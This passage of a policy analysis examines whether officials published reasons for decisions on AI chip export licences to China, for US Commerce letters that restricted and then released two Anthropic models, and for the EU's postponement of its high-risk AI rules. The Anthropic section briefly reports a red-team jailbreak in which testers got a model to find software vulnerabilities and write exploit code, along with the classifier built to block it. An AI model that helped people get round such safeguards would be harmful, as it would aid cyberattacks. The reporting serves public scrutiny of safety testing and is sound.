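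Publishing the chip records is harder. According to Inquisitr, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release them under a provision that permits disclosure when withholding the data would be contrary to the national interest. A ranking member who finds something alarming in the records therefore seems to need the committee's agreement before telling voters about it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had used its access to licensing data before. In its *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), Michael McCaul, then its chairman, described three months of 2022 totals for licences to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List. The totals showed how much trade BIS was allowing with these companies, but not whether any particular sale made sense.

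### What Warren and Meeks asked for

Senator Warren is the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, and Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, is the ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the company Introl, reports that they invoked their statutory powers to demand information about the H200 policy after BIS changed it. BIS does not seem to have answered them publicly.

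Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. He did not elaborate. Such a list would show members of Congress which sales BIS had approved, but not why.

Kessler was speaking around the time of a House hearing on BIS's budget on 14 July. At the hearing, according to the news site Legis1, he gave the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China. He said there had been "very few" shipments. For six months after the rule, the public had depended mainly on anonymous sources to learn how BIS was using it. In May, for example, Reuters reported that BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips.

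On 23 July Warren used her powers again, this time to ask about a side effect of the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) sets out her argument:

1. The Chinese company Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, meaning a company that manufactures chips designed by others.
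2. In January 2025 BIS responded by telling foundries to presume that the advanced chips they export need a licence unless they have made certain checks.
3. That presumption stops a sale only if BIS enforces an underlying licence requirement for the destination, and the AI Diffusion Rule had imposed one worldwide.
4. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, foundries could again supply unvetted intermediaries in other countries.

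Warren thought BIS had created this gap inadvertently. She complained that Kessler had failed to confirm whether BIS was still enforcing the worldwide requirement, which he could have done in a sentence without revealing any company's secrets. Again, no reply seems to have become public. If she was right, this is the kind of mistake officials are more likely to notice when they have to write down what each part of a rule does before they stop enforcing it.

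### The November disclosure

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the public release of an AI chip licence. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) described the release as the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast of Florida, is a Republican, so the president's own party led the release.

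Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them, across 21 applications. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for the online retailer Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of those approved, all appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

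Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share "astonishing" in AsiaOne's report and said it raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted "any serious national security review". The comparison has weaknesses, though. McGuire spoke of chips already sent to China, but the records show approvals, which BIS had marked "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. Inquisitr also cites a Bloomberg Law report that the Pentagon listed some of the recipients only after BIS had approved their licences, so BIS could not have considered those listings in its decisions.

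BIS may also have followed its own rule, which excludes companies on the Entity List and "military end users", as BIS defines them, but does not mention the Pentagon's list. Tencent could meet the Pentagon's definition and not BIS's. Still, anyone comparing the two lists would want to know why one part of the government linked a company to China's military while another let it buy 150,000 AI chips. A short statement of reasons would probably have answered that question.

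Other records concern diversion, in which chips go to someone other than the approved buyer. Nvidia and AMD rated this risk as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Mast said Nvidia had named two firms in its applications that he suspected were smuggling fronts. He discussed what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales to them, so he did not claim to know that it had.

Neither the committee's announcement nor the press coverage describes any reason BIS gave for approving or refusing a sale. The figures suggest that officials were selecting among requests in some way. Nvidia asked for 445,000 chips for Tencent in a single application, and BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent in total. BIS might have been applying the volume cap, acting on concerns about Tencent in particular, or dividing a limited number of chips among many buyers. These explanations would have very different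 implications for the next application.

The data were useful even without reasons. Within a day, outsiders had compared the buyers with the Pentagon's list and asked BIS to account for the overlap, which nobody could have done with the 2023 totals. But the records were already six months old, and the committee released them during a scandal. AsiaOne describes the release as unusual and links it to the scrutiny that followed. If Congress publishes licensing records only when a scandal makes doing so politically attractive, officials deciding on an ordinary application have little reason to expect that anyone outside the government will read it.

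### The case for the sales and the case against

The Commerce Department defended its approvals by citing the January rule, which it said imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies took part in the decisions and that Congress had also received information about denials. Nvidia said the review had lasted more than half a year and BIS had allowed only limited volumes under strict conditions.

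The approval rate gives this defence some support. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved about one chip in four and did not seem to be approving requests "willy nilly". He also called the H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That may reassure Nvidia's investors, but people worried about security need to know how much the chips add to China's computing power, and that proportion could be much larger.

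Critics came from both parties. Meeks said BIS seemed to have approved H200 licences "with little scrutiny" and that the administration had put national security and America's technological lead at risk. At the time of the July hearing, he had also criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in over a decade.

The number of chips that went to China is a poor guide to how careful BIS was. Another analyst, Patrick Moorhead, told CNBC that sales were limited because the Chinese government had not authorised imports. Shipments seem to have grown after Kessler's testimony, since Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200s and related chips in China, but said it had since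 stopped shipping H200s there.

Meeks and McGuire inferred from who the buyers were that scrutiny was weak, while the administration's defenders inferred from how much BIS had turned down that it was careful. An approval rate of a quarter is consistent with either, because officials could have studied each buyer closely or cut every request to a quota without studying anyone. BIS's notes on the reasons for its decisions would settle this.

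### The rule on remote access

BIS's new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad took effect on the day of the committee's release. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called them the first policy response to the Huang scandal. BIS now also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in the United States. Morrison Foerster report that BIS's stated reason for adding these countries was the risk that chips would end up elsewhere.

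BIS also made the foundry rule stricter by narrowing the ways foundries can overcome the presumption that Warren wrote about in her July letter. BIS may have been planning this change before she sent the letter.

BIS gave a clearer reason for this tightening than for the loosening in January. It said that companies could increasingly use advanced American chips over the internet, in data centres in countries where the export restrictions did not apply, and that the new rule would stop them from getting around controls on physical shipments. Critics can check each part of that argument, for example by finding out how much computing power Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

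If controls on shipping chips to China are important enough to protect from circumvention, BIS ought to be able to explain why it relaxed one of them ten months earlier, in the January rule. The two policies are compatible, because BIS can inspect and refuse a licence application, whereas it had no control over a Chinese company renting chips abroad. But in its press release, BIS did not make this argument or announce any change to the H200 policy.

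BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, had ordered and written the rule. Agencies usually don't disclose who wrote their rules. Congress therefore knows whom to question, but the disclosure also makes BIS less answerable for a rule that it issued under its own name and has to apply.

Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators may ask about both policies. Some legislators also want Congress to have a say over chip sales before they happen.

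## The 2026 letters restricting and then releasing Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Eighteen days later it dropped the restriction. It did both by private letter, and most of what the public knows about why the models had become safe to release comes from Anthropic, which wanted to sell them.

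### Is-informed letters

BIS can impose an export control without changing any regulation. It informs a company in a confidential letter that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before restricting those customers publicly.

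A letter's main advantage is speed, since it can take effect as soon as the company receives it. But it also isn't subject to several duties to explain. ECRA exempts it from the APA, and the Congressional Review Act doesn't cover rules about a single named party. The President must explain amendments of the regulations to congressional committees, but neither sending nor withdrawing a letter amends the regulations.

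Other departments may not see the reasoning either. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House hearing in July that "is-informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can therefore block a model worldwide with less consultation than it needs to license a single sale.

The company knows about the letter and has the most to lose from it, but it has little reason to demand a public explanation once officials offer to lift the restriction. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) reported that its co-founder Tom Brown negotiated privately with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic published its own account of the dispute, but not the full terms it agreed to.

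### A voluntary system, then a compulsory letter

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. Officials would get access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who received the models early. The National Security Agency's director would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

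Trump also wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter to Anthropic the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. This objection is legally weaker than it sounds, because the order left agencies' existing statutory powers alone and Lutnick relied on one of them, ECRA. But a developer reading the order could reasonably have concluded that it didn't need permission to release a model.

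Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

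| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided, and how | Did officials publish it? | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Agencies had to design a voluntary review | Trump, by executive order | Yes | Advanced AI raises new security considerations |
| 12 June | All foreign access to both models needed a licence | Lutnick, by letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | No; Bloomberg published a copy four days later | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
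| 26 June | Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 | Lutnick, by letter to Brown | No; journalists obtained it | "Significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards" |
| 30 June | The controls on both models ended | Lutnick, by letter to Brown | In part; he announced it on X | BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned to general sale | Anthropic | Anthropic announced it | Commerce had lifted the controls, and Anthropic had added a safeguard |

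Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the first letter. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the affected product as used by "hundreds of millions of people", so an order about one company can reach far more people than many general rules do.

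The partial release on 26 June covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick listed them in an annex and reserved the right to change the list at any time. A company left off the list could not tell from published information why its competitor had qualified.

### Five explanations for one restriction

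In the first letter, Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

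Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he feared, or why a power tied to certain countries justified a restriction on foreigners from all of them. He stated a danger but gave no facts to support it. Other people, many of them anonymous, supplied the facts, but they didn't all describe the same danger.

An administration official told Axios that another company had reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The official also said that Anthropic had refused to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems (*Scoop*, 2026). A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's attitude. Semafor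 reported a further worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China.

Each explanation implies a different test for when to lift the restriction.

| Explanation | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Anthropic's checks on who its users are |
| Someone had jailbroken Fable 5 | Fable's safeguards |
| Anthropic had responded recklessly | The company's conduct |
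| Government systems were vulnerable | The government's own defences |
| Some Mythos partners had links to China | The list of partners |

Lutnick's phrase "appropriate safeguards" could refer to almost any of these changes. Releasing Mythos to a list of American institutions makes most sense if officials were worried about who was using it, but releasing Fable worldwide four days later is more consistent with worry about the jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported at the time that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

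### Had the danger passed?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public answer. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Keeping Fable from China's military would therefore not have denied it these particular abilities.

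Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company reported that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. It also said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

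This is decent evidence that Anthropic had closed one hole, but people could still find others, and Anthropic expects them to. The evidence also makes the original restriction harder to understand, because if CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, someone in the government must have had another reason to think them inadequate.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, took a much graver view of the jailbreak, saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw. At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks", but when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A published summary of CAISI's findings would have helped outsiders judge whether Sacks or Anthropic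 was closer to the truth.

The public also doesn't know exactly what Anthropic gave in return. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the final letter lists three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed, but set no criteria for doing so. In its own post, Anthropic also promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, which may have been a voluntary offer or a condition of release. A statement of reasons should make clear which, as it should for the 25% charge on H200 sales.

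### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly and quietly on 12 June. If they believed that a model on public sale could help people carry out cyberattacks, waiting for public comments would have given attackers more time. Publishing the jailbreak would have shown attackers how to bypass the model's safeguards. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

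This argument is much weaker for the release. By 30 June officials had spent over two weeks on the problem, Anthropic had a fix, and the restriction was still in force while officials wrote the letter. Commerce's spokesman defended the pace as diligent work done "in just two weeks". That was fast for a government, but adding a page of reasons would hardly have delayed the release.

Publishing reasons in advance also mattered less here than it did for the gun files, which nobody could take back once they were released. Fable runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so Commerce could order the company to cut off access again, although that wouldn't undo an attack someone had already carried out using the model. Even an explanation published on the day of release would therefore have been useful.

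Critics worried that officials were treating Anthropic differently from its competitors. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. He thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible on its face, but called the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts. Without a published standard, a company can suspect that Commerce restricted its model out of hostility, and its competitors can suspect favouritism when the restriction is lifted.

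Some of the criticism came from people sympathetic to the administration. Dean Ball, who had advised it on AI, complained of its willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" remove the best American models from foreign use, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

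A court might have made the government disclose more of its reasoning. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had lost access, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion claimed, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, a kind of claim that can survive ECRA's exemption from the APA. BIS opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 gave that claim some support, because they treated remote use of software as something other than an export. But Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The law firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the letters comes from an interested party.

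### OpenAI and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, without being ordered to. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a wider release.

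A duty to publish reasons that applied only to orders would not cover a request like this, yet OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused one. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. In October, the Pentagon official Emil Michael also described export controls as a way to rein in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

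The framework that Trump ordered in June could have supplied the missing standards. The White House finished it by the August deadline but did not publish it. According to The Next Web, officials had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. Keeping test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that is no reason to hide who makes the decision or how a company can contest it.

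### What Commerce could have published

In any published explanation, officials would have had to leave out the prompts Amazon used, any unrepaired flaws, and weaknesses in government systems, but they could still have explained a lot. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what criteria would justify lifting the order, and who would decide. Officials could have answered these three questions without helping an attacker.

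Anthropic has also proposed a way to describe how serious a jailbreak is without explaining how to do it. Its draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much more they let someone do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them.

An invented statement for 30 June shows how short an explanation could be:

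1. We restricted these models because a tester had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities.
2. We judged that the technique gave attackers a large advantage over other available models, but only for a narrow range of tasks.
3. CAISI has tested the new safeguard and found that it reliably blocks the technique.
4. We will restrict any company's model that presents a similar danger, and lift the restriction once CAISI confirms a fix.

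Anthropic published most of the facts behind points 1 and 3 itself, so the government would have revealed little by confirming them. Point 2 would have been the hardest to write. If officials claimed a large advantage, they would have had to answer Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things, but if they admitted the advantage was small, people would have asked why they had shut down a product used around the world.

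Point 4 would commit Commerce in the way Schauer describes. If a tester later bypassed another company's safeguards with similar results, officials would have to restrict that model too or explain the difference. Officials might reasonably resist a fixed threshold while models' abilities were changing quickly, and a developer might aim to stay just below it. They could reduce both problems by calling the standard provisional and keeping the exact test scores secret.

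## The European Union's postponement of its high-risk AI rules

The American officials who set aside the AI Diffusion Rule, licensed chips to China and released Anthropic's models were required to give the public little or no explanation. The European Commission had to explain much more when it proposed, on 19 November 2025, to delay the most demanding part of the AI Act. Article 296 required it to state reasons. Its own Better Regulation guidelines, which come with a "toolbox" of more than 460 pages, set out how to gather evidence, compare options and consult people. But the obligations it wanted to delay were due to start on 2 August 2026, so it had less than nine months to get a law through the Parliament and the Council.

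The proposal became known as the AI omnibus (an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Parliament endorsed it on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Shumaker. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

### What the omnibus changed

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start a set time after it confirmed that technical standards or other compliance aids were ready, rather than on fixed new dates. It also proposed a final start date in case they were never ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes this proposal, and Cooley lists what the legislators finally adopted.

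| Subject | Before | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | Rules start 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices | Rules start 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
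| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Duty starts 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Public registration of systems whose makers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required, in a simpler form |
| AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No change | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

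The new ban tightened the law, and it covers even some systems not designed to make such images. A developer may not sell a system in the EU if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design.

The legislators adopted the latest dates for the high-risk rules that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. The Commission had offered companies "up to 16 months" more in its announcement, *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025). The final law gives the makers of hiring and education systems the full 16 months, even if the standards are ready sooner.

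The postponement will also outlast the new dates. Under a provision that Cooley describes, a company that has lawfully put a system on the market before the rules start can go on selling it without meeting them, as long as it doesn't materially change the design. A hiring system launched in January 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Under the new one it may never have to, unless its maker redesigns it. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.)

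### The reasons the Commission gave

The Commission made its case in two documents on the same day. The explanatory memorandum, part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), is the short version. The evidence is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Put together, the argument runs:

1. Companies need harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law, and can sometimes assess its own product instead of paying an outside body to do it.
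2. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadline of 31 August 2025.
3. Many member states missed a deadline of 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the rules. Delay there also holds up the approval of the outside bodies that assess products.
4. If the rules started anyway, compliance would be much more expensive and in some cases perhaps impossible.
5. The rules should therefore wait until the standards or equivalent tools are ready, but not indefinitely.

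This is a far better explanation than BIS gave for any of its loosenings. Anyone can check steps 2 and 3, and the remedy in step 5 matches the problem, because the delay would have ended when its justification did. Responses to the Commission's consultations also supported it, as companies developing AI most often named the lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle. Consumer groups and other NGOs objected that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

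The Commission said less about why the standards were late. It had requested them in May 2023, before the AI Act's text was final, and updated the request in June 2025, ten months after the Act entered into force and two months before the deadline. It then wrote that it "takes note" of the failure to deliver. It also cited a lack of guidance, which it was itself responsible for writing. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, argues in *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the postponement may show that the EU institutions failed to set a realistic timetable. A government can let a rule become unworkable and then truthfully give that as its reason for postponing it. A duty to state reasons will not expose this unless it also requires officials to explain how the problem arose.

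### Where the savings estimate came from

The Commission estimated that the delay would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year. It published its calculation in the staff document, so readers can check how it reached the estimate.

It began with its 2021 estimate of what the high-risk rules would cost all companies together if standards were available: €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It then needed to know how much more they would cost without standards. In September 2025 it surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the AI Act early, and received 44 replies. On this question, 20% of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% a rise of 20–50%. The others gave no figure. The Commission turned these answers into an average increase of 34%:

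- 34% of €200 million is €68 million.
- 34% of €600 million is €204 million.

At most 44 companies replied, so those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered the question. The estimate for the whole EU therefore rests on the guesses of 9 or 18 companies, all of which stood to gain from a delay. But the average is 34% if one counts the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise it to about 57%, so the Commission may have understated the extra cost. It conceded in the same document that no reliable calculations of compliance costs existed.

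The estimate is weak, but it is open to this kind of criticism because the Commission published the method.

The change to fixed dates also undermines the savings figure, because companies save this money only if the standards are ready when the rules start. The Commission's mechanism would have made that likely, at least until the final date. Under the adopted law, if CEN and CENELEC are late again, companies will face the same extra costs in December 2027, or legislators will be asked for another delay.

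### Why there was no impact assessment

Under the Better Regulation rules, the Commission should normally carry out an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and the Commission has more than one way to act. Staff compare the options, including their drawbacks, and hold a public consultation of at least twelve weeks. If the Commission exempts a proposal, it should instead publish an "analytical document" within three months, setting out the evidence and the costs.

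The Commission explained in the memorandum why it had not carried out an assessment. It said that the amendments were "technical in nature", that they concerned rules politicians had already agreed, and that there were no options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It added that the staff document examined the reasoning and likely effects, often building on the AI Act's original impact assessment. The Commission had also consulted fairly widely in 2025. It received 718 responses to three consultations in the spring and 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn, though these covered much more than the AI Act.

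It is hard to accept that there were no options, because governments and lobbyists were discussing several within four months. The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates and named the two that became law. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that Ireland supported further thought about a German idea to give member states longer to set up their authorities, or to hold off legal action against those that were late. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, or a delay only for obligations that companies could not meet without the standards. NHTSA lost the airbag case because it ignored an alternative that was no more obvious than these.

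Lack of time would have been a better argument for the Commission to make. The standards bodies missed their deadline eleven months before the rules were due to apply, and a full assessment with a twelve-week consultation would have taken up much of that period. But making this argument would have led people to ask why the Commission had not prepared earlier.

The missing assessment matters most for the people the rules were meant to protect. In the memorandum, the Commission wrote that it did not expect the proposal to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights. In the staff document, it acknowledged that postponement could delay the Act's benefits for those rights. It called this proportionate because unworkable or extremely costly rules would restrict another right, the freedom to conduct a business. The argument is respectable, but it is one paragraph long and contains no facts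 about anyone's exposure to bias or error. The Commission also expected no change in safety, although it was proposing to delay the rules for AI in products such as medical devices by up to a year.

It had some of the information needed for a fuller answer. To calculate what companies would save on registration, it estimated that up to 7,425 of them supplied AI that might be high-risk. It did not address how many people those companies' systems would assess during the delay, which existing laws would protect those people, or how many systems would permanently escape the rules by reaching the market before they applied.

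### The critics

*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), by the Berlin think tank the Jacques Delors Centre, is the fullest criticism of the evidence and also covers a companion proposal on data protection. The centre argues that the Commission called its work a cost-benefit analysis but counted only savings. Under the Commission's own toolbox, staff should set estimates of savings beside indirect costs and lost benefits, so that cutting costs does not make a rule less effective. Companies that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 also faced new uncertainty. The centre overstates its case when it says that the Commission considered no negative effects, since the staff document discusses delayed protection, but it is right that nobody measured them.

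Niestadt reports similar doubts more neutrally. She presents the Commission's "technical" defence alongside the toolbox's requirement for an assessment whenever there is a choice between policy options. She also calls the consultations "quite brief"; the call for evidence on the omnibus lasted four weeks. The European consumer organisation BEUC told legislators that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and a researcher at Amnesty International warned that people would have even less protection against harmful AI. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, another think tank, however, thought the longer timetable was reasonable but doubted that the Commission had an overall digital strategy.

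### What legislators did with the reasons

In September 2025, the Parliament urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all its legislative proposals. Six months later, the Parliament's two responsible committees backed their version of the omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, although the Commission's proposal had no impact assessment. The Parliament can commission its own assessment, as it had for proposals on migrant smuggling, but by the end of March the Delors Centre judged it was too late to do so for the AI omnibus.

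The deadline put legislators in a weak position. If they had held out for better evidence, the high-risk rules would have taken effect in August without standards, an outcome few of them wanted. Finland objected even to adding new bans, because the extra negotiation would push adoption closer to August and give companies less notice.

Published reasons did give legislators useful information on smaller points. The Commission had estimated that abolishing registration for supposedly exempt systems would save each company about €100, or €148,500 a year across the EU. The Delors Centre weighed this modest saving against the loss of a tool that let authorities and the public see which systems companies had declared exempt. Data protection authorities and civil society groups also opposed the change, and the legislators kept registration. They might have kept it without the Commission's estimate,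 but such a small saving made the proposal hard to defend.

Published reasons can also be unclear. One draft recital stated that amendments were necessary "to address certain implementation challenges". Estonia, which was taking part in the negotiation, asked the drafters to say what the challenges were, commenting that the point was hard to understand for anyone who had not worked on implementing the Act. The preceding recital did mention the late standards and authorities.

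The ban on sexual deepfakes had even less preparation than the delay. Spain suggested it during the negotiations, and the Council and Parliament took it up, so it was not in the proposal that the Commission had consulted on and explained. The EU's procedures for evidence mainly bind the Commission, and legislators can later tighten or loosen a proposal without repeating them.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into other urgent proposals

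Six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission had mishandled three earlier sets of proposals. She has made no finding about the AI omnibus, but the same Better Regulation rules were at issue, and one of the earlier sets, on companies' duties to prevent environmental and human-rights harm, was part of the same simplification programme as the omnibus. The Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions and can recommend changes, but she cannot cancel a proposal.

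The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* describes how the Commission skipped impact assessments, citing urgency.

| Proposal | Why the Commission called it urgent | Record of the exemption | Analytical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate sustainability duties, February 2025 | Weak European competitiveness, and reporting duties about to apply | An email asking for a staff working document, without a reason | No complaint about its timing |
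| Migrant smuggling, November 2023 | Rising migration and the needs of Europol, the EU's police agency | None shown to the Ombudsman | Four and a half and five and a half months after the proposals |
| Environmental conditions for farmers, March 2024 | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | None shown to the Ombudsman | More than nine months after the proposal, and seven months after it became law |

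The toolbox allows exemptions for "political urgency" but does not define it. Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast, as it had to during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She objected that, on the Commission's reading, anything could be urgent if its political leaders decided so. In the sustainability case, she noted that the Commission had called simplification a "priority" on its website and "critical" and urgent in the proposal. She did not think that being a priority was the same as being urgent.

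The farming case shows why it matters when reasons are published. The Parliament and the Council passed the law within two months, so nobody could use the analytical document when deciding whether to support it. The Commission had consulted the four main farming organisations but no environmental groups, because it wanted to hear from those "directly concerned". Anjinho was not convinced that this description excluded environmental groups, since the proposal might affect the environment.

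Haste also limited criticism inside the Commission. Its departments normally comment on one another's drafts before it adopts a proposal, and the fast-track procedure gives them 48 hours to do so. For the sustainability proposal, they had less than 24 hours, over a weekend.

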